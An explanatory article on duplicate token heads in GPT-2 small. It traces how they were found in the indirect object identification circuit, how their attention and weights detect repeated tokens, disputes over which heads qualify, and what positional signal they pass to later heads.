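# Duplicate token heads in transformer language models

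## What a duplicate token head is and how the type was discovered

A duplicate token head is an attention head in a transformer language model that attends from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it attends from the second "John" to the first. Wang, Variengien and colleagues named the type in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They were at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studying how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes that sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms people can understand.

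### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions, and in GPT-2 they move it only forwards, so position 9 can draw on only positions 0 to 9.

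*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's computation splits into two separable parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much weight the head gives each position. For a current position $i$ and a source position $j$, it computes the score $x_i^\top W_{QK} x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix learned in training. A softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over the source positions available to the head. A head attends to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes. The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, a weighted sum of what the matrix $W_{OV}$ extracts from each source position.

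An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing its query, key, or value. The query comes from the current position, and the later head compares it with the key, which comes from the source position. The value is the content that the head moves from the source position when it attends there. The discovery of the duplicate token heads involved all three routes.

Researchers label heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so "3.0" or "L3H0" means head 0 of layer 3. The dot separates the two numbers and is not a decimal point, so 0.1 and 0.10 are different heads, the second and the eleventh of the first layer.

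### The task: which name comes next

Wang and colleagues called their task indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and breaks off just before the receiver's name. The example sentence splits into fourteen tokens:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
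| Token | When | Mary | and | John | went | to | the | store | , | John | gave | a | drink | to |
| Label | | IO | | S1 | S1+1 | | | | | S2 | | | | END |

IO marks the indirect object, S1 and S2 the two mentions of the subject, and END the last position, where the model predicts the next token. (Some software puts a special start token in front of the text, which shifts every number up by one.)

The team generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random places, objects and names. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, each one token long. Either name could come first, so the order of the names alone did not reveal the answer. The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times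 as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases. Its probability averaged only 49%, because a sentence like this can also continue with words such as "the" or "them". The logit difference compares only the two names, so it excludes those words.

That choice depends on detecting that "John" has occurred twice, which is hard to do at the last position. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook that retraces the IOI result, explains why. A head at END that puts a weight of 0.3 on each of two "John" tokens produces the same output as one that puts 0.6 on a single "John", so the number of mentions is hard to recover. The problem is much easier at position 9, where the current token is "John" and a head only has to check whether the same token has appeared before.

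### The circuit and its classes of heads

Wang and colleagues described a simple three-step procedure that solves the task: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs more than once, and output the one that is left. They matched these steps to three main classes of heads. Duplicate token heads act at S2, attend to S1, and write a signal at S2 that the token is a repeat. S-Inhibition heads act at END, where they read that signal from S2 and use it to make the name mover heads attend less to the subject. Name mover heads, also at END, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

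The steps match the heads only loosely, since no class of heads lists the names. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, orders the steps to fit the heads better: identify the repeated names, inhibit them, then attend to the remaining names and predict those.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
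| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies by head |

Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way to detect the repeat. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Backup name movers normally contribute little, but they copy the name when experimenters disable the regular name movers.

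A circuit here is a subset of a model's components that is responsible for one behaviour. To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues removed all the other components, a method called knockout. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on its average value, so they replaced the output with its mean over a set of reference prompts. This removes the information that varies between those prompts and keeps the information they share.

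The team took its means over "ABC" prompts, which keep the IOI templates but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name is a repeat. When the team knocked out every head outside the circuit this way, the remaining 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

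The count of 26 depends partly on which heads are included. Wang and colleagues kept eight backup heads, those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and called this choice arbitrary. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2022 workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives a count of 28 heads, also in seven classes. According to TransformerLens, a later revision of the paper added 9.0 to the backup name movers and removed 11.3.

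### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The researchers did not set out to find a head that detects duplicates. They started at the logits and asked, step by step, which heads fed the part they had just identified. The tool for this was path patching, a method they introduced to measure what one head sends directly to another. It takes a pair of prompts, an IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart, and works as follows:

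1. Run the model on both prompts and store the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head held at its stored IOI output, except the sender, whose output comes from the ABC prompt. Record the input that the chosen receivers would now get.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, give the receivers that recorded input, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

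Holding the other heads fixed blocks any influence that passes through a third head. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" path may run through them. If the logit difference falls, the sender's effect on the receivers was helping with the task. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With the final logits as receiver, patching any of three heads at END (9.6, 9.9 or 10.0) caused a large drop. These heads attended strongly to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59. A separate test of their OV circuits showed that they copy names in general. When applied to the residual stream at a name, each head's OV matrix put that name among the five top-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The three heads were therefore called name movers.

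Wang and colleagues next looked at why the name movers chose "Mary". The name movers' values seemed only to copy, and the indirect object comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much about the task, so the remaining candidate was the queries at END. Patching the paths into those queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from the indirect object towards S1, so Wang and colleagues named them S-Inhibition heads.

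The output of the S-Inhibition heads carried information about S1's position, even though these heads attended to S2 rather than S1, with an average weight of 0.51 on S2. Some earlier head must have moved the information from S1 (position 3) to S2 (position 9), where the S-Inhibition heads could read it through their values. To find that head, the team patched the path from each head at S2 into those values. On the ABC prompt, position 9 holds a name that has not occurred before, so a head that responds to repeats produces a different output there.

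Four heads produced a significant drop. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attended from S2 to S1 (from the second "John" to the first), and Wang and colleagues named them duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attended from S2 to S1+1 (from the second "John" to "went").

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had described the year before, attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. They usually continue a repeated sequence by raising the score of "went" after a second "John" if "John went" appeared earlier. To do this, they depend on a previous token head, which records at "went" that the token before it was "John". Path patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at S1+1 found two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as evidence that the name is repeated. Nanda clarifies that duplicate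 token heads and induction heads write separately into the residual stream at S2, from which the S-Inhibition heads read, although the published diagram of the circuit can give the impression that duplicate token heads feed the induction heads.

A TransformerLens notebook found similar results with a quicker, rougher method, using eight prompts and patching whole heads at all positions. Its ten most influential heads included 5.5, 6.9 and 3.0, of which only 3.0 attended from the second mention to the first. Head 0.1 was not among the ten. The notebook's comparison prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so a different name is repeated. Its test therefore measures how much a head contributes to identifying which name is repeated, whereas the ABC prompts remove the repeat altogether. The two rankings need not agree, but both support 3.0.

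Wang and colleagues used the name "duplicate token head" for a two-part hypothesis that the head attends to the previous occurrence of a token and copies the position of that occurrence to the current one. They supported the first part with a test on sequences of random tokens, where heads 0.1 and 3.0 again attended strongly to earlier copies. They said they had lacked time to check whether the QK matrix, applied to the token embeddings, detects matching tokens, and whether the OV matrix copies positional information. Path patching could not answer either question, because it shows that a connection matters but not what information it carries. Nanda's glossary uses a narrower and better-supported definition based only on attention to earlier copies, so a head can meet it without playing any part in the IOI task.

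### The third, "fuzzy" head

The paper's main text describes two duplicate token heads, but its full list of the circuit has three. The team found the third, 0.10, in a different search. The search just described traced paths into the values of the S-Inhibition heads, because the values mattered most. The team also patched paths into those heads' keys at S2, which help determine how strongly the heads attend to that position. Three new heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, contributed to the right answer through the keys. Paths into the queries had no significant effect.

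Like 0.1 and 3.0, head 0.10 attended from S2 to S1, but it also gave noticeable weight to the tokens in between. Wang and colleagues called it a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, and they called 5.8 and 5.9, whose patterns were similarly blurred, fuzzy induction heads. They hypothesized, but did not test, that all three amplify the signal that the sharper heads write at S2. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also had an effect through the keys, but in the opposite direction, slightly against the right answer.

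The three heads in this class resemble each other more in attention pattern than in function. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 supply content that the S-Inhibition heads carry to END, while 0.10 influences where the S-Inhibition heads attend. The evidence that 0.10 shares the attention pattern is also weaker, because the random-token test identified the other two heads but not 0.10.

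## How the head finds a repeated token, and which heads earn the name

The matching is easiest to follow in layer 0, where no earlier layer has changed the head's input. The residual stream at position $i$ holds only the token's embedding $e_i$ plus the position's embedding $p_i$. The score that a layer-0 head computes for a source position $j$ therefore expands into four terms:

$$(e_i+p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j+p_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j$$

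The first term compares the two tokens, the second compares the two positions, and the last two each compare a token with a position. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) worked this out for GPT-2 small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, including two details that the formula omits. Before each vector enters the head, a step called LayerNorm rescales it, which divides each term by a factor reflecting how widely the vector's entries vary. The queries also include a constant bias, which adds one term for the source token alone and one for the source position alone, for six terms in all.

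A head finds repeats if the token-token term is large for identical tokens and small for different ones. Before rescaling, the term has the same value wherever the two copies appear, because a token has the same embedding at every position. The position terms can make the head attend more to near or distant copies.

### A small example

The current token also matches itself. Take the second "John" in the IOI example, at position 9, where the head can attend to ten tokens. Suppose that each "John" gets a score of 6 and every other token a score of 0 (numbers invented for illustration). The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total:

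$$A_{9,3} = A_{9,9} = \frac{e^6}{2e^6 + 8} \approx 0.495$$

The head gives just under half its attention to the earlier "John", the same amount to the current one, and about 0.001 to each of the other eight tokens. If position 9 held a name that had not occurred before, the only match would be the current token, which would get a weight of 0.98. A head that weights all copies equally therefore puts about half its attention on the current token when there is one earlier copy, and about a third when there are two.

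A small bias toward nearby tokens changes the attention split considerably. If the position terms add 1 to the current token's score, the weight on the earlier "John" falls from 0.495 to 0.27.

### What the weights show

Wang and colleagues had left open whether the QK matrix works as such a "collision detector". Kamoda and colleagues partly answered this while studying how GPT-2 joins word fragments such as "sap" and "iens". They computed the token-token term for a random sample of the vocabulary. For head 0.1, the scores ranged from −47 to 127, and a token-by-token grid of the scores showed a clear diagonal line, which means that pairs of identical tokens scored highest. Head 0.7, which does join fragments, had no such line.

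The token-token term also outweighs position in head 0.1. The head's position-position term stayed roughly between −40 and 0, a much narrower range. At position 500 in ordinary web text, the head attended mostly to the current token, although the position terms alone would have spread its attention over several recent tokens.

A duplicate token head can also give high scores to tokens that are related but not identical. When the current token is "Obama", "Barack" has the third-highest token-token score in head 0.1, out of 50,257 possible tokens. Some overlap of this kind is expected, because each head in GPT-2 small compares tokens using queries and keys of only 64 numbers, and tokens with similar embeddings tend to get similar keys.

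The analysis covers only layer 0. Head 3.0 reads a residual stream that three layers have already changed, so its matching cannot be inferred from the embeddings in the same way. The evidence that it matches repeated tokens comes from its attention patterns.

### The duplicate score

Wang and colleagues measured those patterns on text without meaning. They drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the sequence once, so that every token in the second half had a copy exactly 100 positions earlier. A head's duplicate score is its average attention to that copy:

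$$\text{duplicate score} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=100}^{199} A_{i,\,i-100}$$

Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three highest of the model's 144 heads, but the fuzzy head 0.10 did not stand out. On ordinary web text, 0.10 attended strongly to the current token. When that token was a repeated name, it also attended to the previous occurrence, but only over a short range, so random tokens with a gap of 100 are a poor test for this kind of head.

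Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the test with 128 such sequences, drawing on the commoner part of the vocabulary. They also measured each head's average attention to the current token, over all 200 positions:

| Head | Duplicate score | Attention to current token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.639 |
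| 3.0 | 0.660 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.918 |
| 1.11 | 0.030 | 0.900 |
| 0.10 | outside the top ten (0.023 or less) | 0.235 |

Head 0.1 is again in the top three, but it scored only about a fifth as high as heads 0.5 and 3.0. The next highest, head 7.1, scored 0.045.

Distance explains much of the gap. Head 0.1 favours nearby copies, and its attention to them falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Head 0.5 attends more evenly to near and far copies, although it treats some very common tokens, such as the comma, the full stop and "and", as one group. Head 0.10 also favours nearby copies and puts only about a quarter of its attention on repeats. In the IOI example the two mentions of "John" are six tokens apart, so 0.1 and 0.10 can matter there and still score badly at a distance of 100 tokens.

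The fixed gap is a weakness of the test because a head that always attended exactly 100 positions back would get a perfect score without comparing any tokens. The weights rule this out for head 0.1, but ruling it out for head 3.0 requires evidence from text in which the gap varies.

### The same heads in ordinary sentences

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) tests attention heads with 100 sets of three sentences he wrote. In each set, one sentence repeats a content word ("The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine"), another replaces the second mention with a synonym ("physician"), and the third has no repeated content word. Hit attention is a head's average attention from a repeated word to its first mention. Selectivity is hit attention divided by the head's average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position.

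Four heads stood out, with selectivity of 51 or more, while the fifth-highest reached only 2.7. Balogh then measured selectivity on 761 passages from Wikipedia, which contained 35,998 pairs of repeated tokens:

| Head | Hit attention | Selectivity | Attention to synonym, as share of hit attention | Selectivity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.478 | 146 | 8% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 0.452 | 74 | 1% | 54 |
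| 1.11 | 0.478 | 53 | 29% | 23 |
| 3.0 | 0.277 | 51 | 25% | 15 |

Three of the hit values are a little under one half, as the softmax example predicts for a head that attends equally to the current token and one earlier copy. Head 1.11 scores as high as 0.1 here but only 0.030 when the copy is 100 tokens back, so it too seems to work mainly at short range. A model with the same architecture but random weights had no such heads, so training produces them.

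Balogh also tested how exact the match must be, replacing the second mention of each of 100 target words with words whose embeddings were progressively less similar to it. Similarity was measured by cosine, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For "chapter", the replacements ran from "sections" (0.9) through "trilogy" (0.5) to "sulfur" (0.1). Attention to the target fell smoothly in all four heads. At a similarity of 0.9, head 0.5 kept only 17% of the attention it gave an exact repeat, while head 0.1 kept 44%, head 1.11 kept 50% and head 3.0 kept 53%. By a similarity of 0.4, attention in heads 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 had dropped to background level. The heads therefore detect near-identity, with different tolerances, and head 0.5 is the strictest.

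Balogh also removed the four heads together and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with a repeat and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Setting the outputs to zero instead raised it by 14.3% on sentences with a repeat and barely changed it on sentences without one. Balogh relies on the averages, as Wang and colleagues did for their knockouts, and concludes that the heads also do something unrelated to repetition. This is plausible for heads 0.1 and 0.5, which attend to the current token when it is new and so still output some information about it.

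### The dispute over head 3.0

Balogh nevertheless removed head 3.0 from the list. He argues that it attends to all earlier text whether or not anything repeats. He ranks it only 50th of 144 heads by duplicate score, while Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked it second when they rescored the heads.

The reclassification rests on a control experiment in which Balogh kept the sequence length at 200 tokens, varied the number of different tokens in the earlier text from 5 to 180, and presented new tokens that matched none of them. A head produced a false positive if a new token's attention exceeded 0.1. In a related analysis, Balogh defines this attention as the total over all the earlier text. Head 0.1 produced false positives for at most 4.0% of the new tokens, and head 0.5 for at most 0.7%. Head 3.0 produced them for every new token, even when the earlier text contained only 5 different tokens.

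This control cannot support the conclusion, because attention weights always sum to one, even when there is no repeat to find. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 pass because they attend to the current token, which matches itself. Head 3.0 generally gives the current token little attention, so most of its attention must go to earlier positions, and it exceeds the threshold however well it recognises repeats. The three heads that Balogh used for comparison, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, also failed every time, even though they respond to repeats very reliably. All three are among the strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small, with an average attention above 0.9 to the token after an earlier copy in the test by Yamagiwa and colleagues.

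When head 3.0 finds no repeated token, it probably attends mainly to the first token of the text. Transformers often use that token as an "attention sink", which takes the attention not needed elsewhere. Kamoda and colleagues traced a mechanism for this in layer 0 of GPT-2 to the unusually high variance of the first position's embedding. Whether the same mechanism explains a head in layer 3 is untested. Head 3.0 does not, however, spread its attention over everything. Balogh found that its attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position averaged 0.005, while an even spread over a sentence of about ten words would give each position about 0.1. The similarity experiment also supports this, since 3.0 stopped attending to the target once the second word was sufficiently different.

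The 50th place is harder to explain. Balogh reports the rank without the scores behind it, and it fits poorly with his own sentence test, where 3.0 had the fourth-highest selectivity of all the heads. It also conflicts with two measurements on repeated random tokens, from 2022 and 2026, that both put 3.0 in the top three. Balogh also found that removing 3.0 alone changed perplexity by half a per cent or less, and took this as a sign that the head contributes little of its own. But a head can matter a lot for one task and have little effect on the average sentence, and path patching had already shown that 3.0 matters for IOI. On this evidence, 3.0 should still be called a duplicate token head.

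### Replacing 0.10 with 0.5

Yamagiwa and colleagues made a different change to the list, replacing head 0.10 with 0.5 because 0.5 had the highest duplicate score and 0.10 was not among the top ten. They were comparing ways to measure, from the weights alone, how strongly one head feeds another, and used the labels from the IOI circuit, with this change, to check their results.

This correction is sound for a list of attention patterns, since head 0.5 is the clearest duplicate token head in GPT-2 small at long range and the most exact. It would be a mistake to apply it to the IOI circuit, which included 0.10 because of its effect on the S-Inhibition heads and never included 0.5. When Wang and colleagues knocked out 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 from the circuit together, its logit difference fell to 0.60. With only 0.10 of the three left in place it was 1.66, compared with 1.90 for 0.1 and 1.05 for 3.0.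 By this measure, 0.10 contributes more to the task than 3.0, even though 0.10 shows the attention pattern most weakly and 3.0 is among the heads that show it most strongly.

### What the names commit their users to

The confusion comes partly from the way researchers name heads. Some names, such as "duplicate token head" and "previous token head", describe where a head attends, while others, such as "S-Inhibition head" and "name mover head", describe what a head does in one circuit. Researchers can check the first kind of name on any text by inspecting attention weights, but checking the second kind requires an intervention on a task. Wang and colleagues used both kinds, and their hypothesis about duplicate token heads linked an attention pattern to a function, so later researchers could take the name to refer to either.

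Induction heads also have a behavioural and a mechanistic definition. The behavioural definition, from Olsson and colleagues (2022), requires that on repeated random tokens the head attends to the token after the earlier copy and raises that token's score. The mechanistic definition requires that the head does this by reading what a previous token head wrote at that position. Wang and colleagues confirmed the behaviour for heads 5.5 and 6.9 but did not do the fuller check of the weights. Even a well-tested behavioural label is not enough to establish a head's function, since in the IOI circuit these two heads signal a repeated token instead of continuing a sequence.

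The new name "anti-induction" adds to the difficulty. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, use it for copying backwards, where A B C D E is followed by E D C B A. They trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters and found anti-induction scores near zero, even in models trained on many reversed sequences. To predict the next token in a reversed sequence, a head would need to attend to the position before the earlier copy. A duplicate token head attends to the copy itself, and an induction head attends to the position after it. The low scores are therefore evidence that these models lack duplicate token heads only if the score counts attention to the copy itself, which is unclear from the name.

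Balogh renames heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 "Bloom filter" heads, after a 1970 data structure that records items in a fixed number of bits. A Bloom filter always recognizes an item it has stored, but it sometimes reports one it hasn't, and does so more often as it fills up. Balogh acknowledges that the heads were already known as duplicate token heads, but argues that the older type was tied to repeated names, while these heads respond to any repeated token. However, Wang and colleagues had tested for the type on random tokens from the start. Balogh's comparison group was also weak, because it consisted of the other heads in the top 15 by duplicate score, and in the rescoring by Yamagiwa and colleagues, scores fall below 0.05 after third place.

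The new name also implies a particular algorithm, but only head 1.11 shows any sign of it. Its false positive rate rose from 62.7% with 5 different tokens to 97.3% with 20, then stayed at 100%. Balogh reports a perfect fit to the Bloom filter formula, but the fit has two free parameters and only two of the five data points are below 100%. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 do not follow the formula at all. Their false positives remain rare at 180 tokens, where a 64-bit Bloom filter would be wrong more than 94% of the time. Balogh does not explain why. One simple explanation is that an attention head keeps a separate key for every earlier token and compares the current token with each of them, whereas a Bloom filter has to compress all the earlier tokens into a few bits.

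## What the head writes and how later heads use it

Attention weights show which positions a duplicate token head attends to, but later heads respond only to what it writes. According to Wang and colleagues, the head writes the position of the first "John" (position 3) into the residual stream at the second (position 9). The S-Inhibition heads move this information to position 13, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they match the key at position 3 less well. The name movers' attention then shifts to "Mary" at position 1.

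Wang and colleagues described this as communication by pointer, because the heads pass on a location instead of the content stored there. The same behavior could also arise if the S-Inhibition heads copied "John" itself to position 13 and the name movers avoided any position that holds "John". To tell the two mechanisms apart, the team needed prompts in which avoiding the name and avoiding its position would have different effects.

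### Separating the place from the name

The team ran the model on a normal IOI prompt but replaced the output of the four S-Inhibition heads with their output on a second prompt, the donor. Everything after those heads then recomputed. The donor's output can carry a position signal (where the repeated name first stood) and a token signal (which name it is). Changing the donor's names or their order alters one signal or both. For the example sentence, the six combinations look like this, with the average logit difference over the team's prompts:

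| Donor: first two names, then the giver | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Tom … Tom | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Tom and Alice … Tom | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

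The logit difference always compares "Mary" with "John", the names in the original prompt. The two most informative donors are those in which position and name conflict. The logit difference still favored "Mary", by 1.77, when the donor had the right position but the wrong name, and it favored "John" when the donor had the right name but the wrong position. Position therefore outweighs the name, so "pointer" is a better description than "copy".

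Wang and colleagues summarised the six results as a sum of two effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values lie 0.14 to 0.45 above the fit, so a small part of the logit difference in favor of the correct name seems to depend on neither signal.

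### Where the position signal comes from

To find the source of the position signal, the team repeated the experiment one step earlier, patching the outputs of the duplicate token heads and induction heads. Altering the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-Inhibition heads, while changing only the name produced less than 8%.

The token signal must therefore come mostly from elsewhere. The most likely source is the residual stream at S2, which has held "John" since the embedding, so the S-Inhibition heads can read the name from there without a duplicate token head. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes duplicate token heads as writing both the position and the identity of the repeated name. They may well write both, but this evidence suggests that the IOI circuit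 makes little use of the identity.

The team patched the duplicate token heads and induction heads at the same time, so the 88% is a combined figure and does not show how much of the position signal comes from each type.

The knockouts inside the isolated circuit give some idea of how much each type matters. The whole circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1, which falls to 0.97 without the four induction heads and to 0.60 without the three duplicate token heads. Removing either type lowers the logit difference by more than two thirds, so neither type can fully make up for the loss of the other. The gains from restoring duplicate token heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 one at a time add up to 2.81, more than the 2.50 lost when all three are removed, so their contributions overlap a little.

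These numbers measure how much the heads matter, not what their signal contains, because a knockout removes all information about the repeat, including its position.

### What kind of position?

The position signal could be an absolute position ("position 3"), a distance ("six tokens back") or a place in an order ("the second name"). Wang and colleagues tested absolute position by using donors with a longer opening, which moved every name but kept the distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference was almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56. They concluded that absolute position does not matter and guessed that the signal is mainly the distance from S1 to S2, but said they did not have a complete answer.

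Later work found that the guess was wrong, at least for the induction heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a small number of learned directions called features. Removing any one of three features from the attention output of layer 5 noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens whose earlier copy came just before or just after "and". This suggested that the position signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

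The team then tested this idea without the autoencoders. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text both at the start and between S1 and S2. Only the repeated name's side of "and" stayed the same, yet the model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they instead replaced only "and" with "alongside", the model kept 43%. If the signal were based on distance, the first change should have reduced the logit difference much more than the second.

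The circuit's induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, and the result may not carry over to duplicate token heads. An induction head at S2 attends to the token after S1. If the repeated name came first, that token is "and", which makes the two cases easy to tell apart. A duplicate token head attends to S1, where the residual stream holds nothing about the words that follow. Head 3.0 could still detect that "and" came before S1 if an earlier head had moved that information there, but heads 0.1 and 0.10 could not, because they are in layer 0.

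Work on the name movers also suggests that they use the order of the names. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token. They removed candidate signals one by one until the attention fell below a threshold, then had a language model describe each signal from texts in which it was strong. One of their prompts was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition head 8.6 wrote the same signal at END, and name mover 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched.

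In this prompt, the signal at END therefore matches the name to choose rather than the name to avoid, which has the same effect when there are only two names. When the indirect object came first, head 9.9 relied on different signals with vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive, since a language model both wrote and judged them. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed their statistical test.

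### What a layer-0 head writes

The patching experiments show what later heads depend on, while the weights show what a head can write. The calculation is simplest for a layer-0 head that attends only to copies of the current token, including the current token itself. Every copy has the same token embedding $e$, and the attention weights sum to one, so the output at position $i$ is approximately

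$$\frac{1}{s}\,W_{OV}\Big(e + \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the position embedding of each copy and $s$ is the LayerNorm scale, treated as equal for all copies. The head writes a transformed copy of the token's embedding plus a weighted average of the positions where the token occurs.

For a new name at position 9, the part in brackets is $e + p_9$. For the second "John", with attention split evenly between the two copies, it is $e + \tfrac12 p_3 + \tfrac12 p_9$. The two differ only by the position term $\tfrac12(p_3 - p_9)$, so in a head of this kind, only information about where the copies are shows that a token is a repeat. The approximation suits heads 0.1 and 0.5, but not the fuzzy head 0.10.

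Later parts of the model can use this information only if $W_{OV}$ preserves it. Head 0.5's $W_{OV}$ does, and neuron 1168 in the first MLP is one of the neurons that use the information. The head's contribution to this neuron's input decreases almost linearly with the position the head attends to. For a token at position 500 with a copy at position 200, the head contributes the average of the values for the two positions, which is higher than the value for 500 alone.

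This alone would not identify repeats, because a new token at position 100 would get an even higher value. But the other heads and the token's own position embedding largely cancel the slope. After about the first 200 tokens, the total position contribution for a new token stays near −0.2. A repeated token gets an additional amount proportional to its average distance from its copies, about 1.0 at 100 tokens. The neuron tends to respond to words that recur about once a paragraph, and not to common words, whose copies are too close together.

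Neuron 1168 shows how a model can use positions to detect repetition, but it probably plays no part in IOI, because head 0.5 is not in the IOI circuit and a gap of six tokens would add less than 0.1 to the neuron's input.

### Two components of head 3.0

The formula does not apply to head 3.0, whose input is no longer just embeddings. Researchers have instead looked for parts of its OV matrix that line up with the heads that read from it. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for this purpose. If $W_1$ is the OV matrix of the earlier head and $W_2$ is the matrix with which the later head reads, the score is

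$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The score is high when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head reads strongly. For an effect through the values, as between 3.0 and the S-Inhibition heads, $W_2$ is the later head's OV matrix.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that the score was too noisy when they applied it to whole heads of GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore split each matrix by singular value decomposition:

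$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Each of the 64 components reads along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along one direction, $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. Components 1 and 2 of head 3.0 had far higher scores with S-Inhibition head 7.9 than the other 62. On long sequences of random tokens, the head's output along their two write directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

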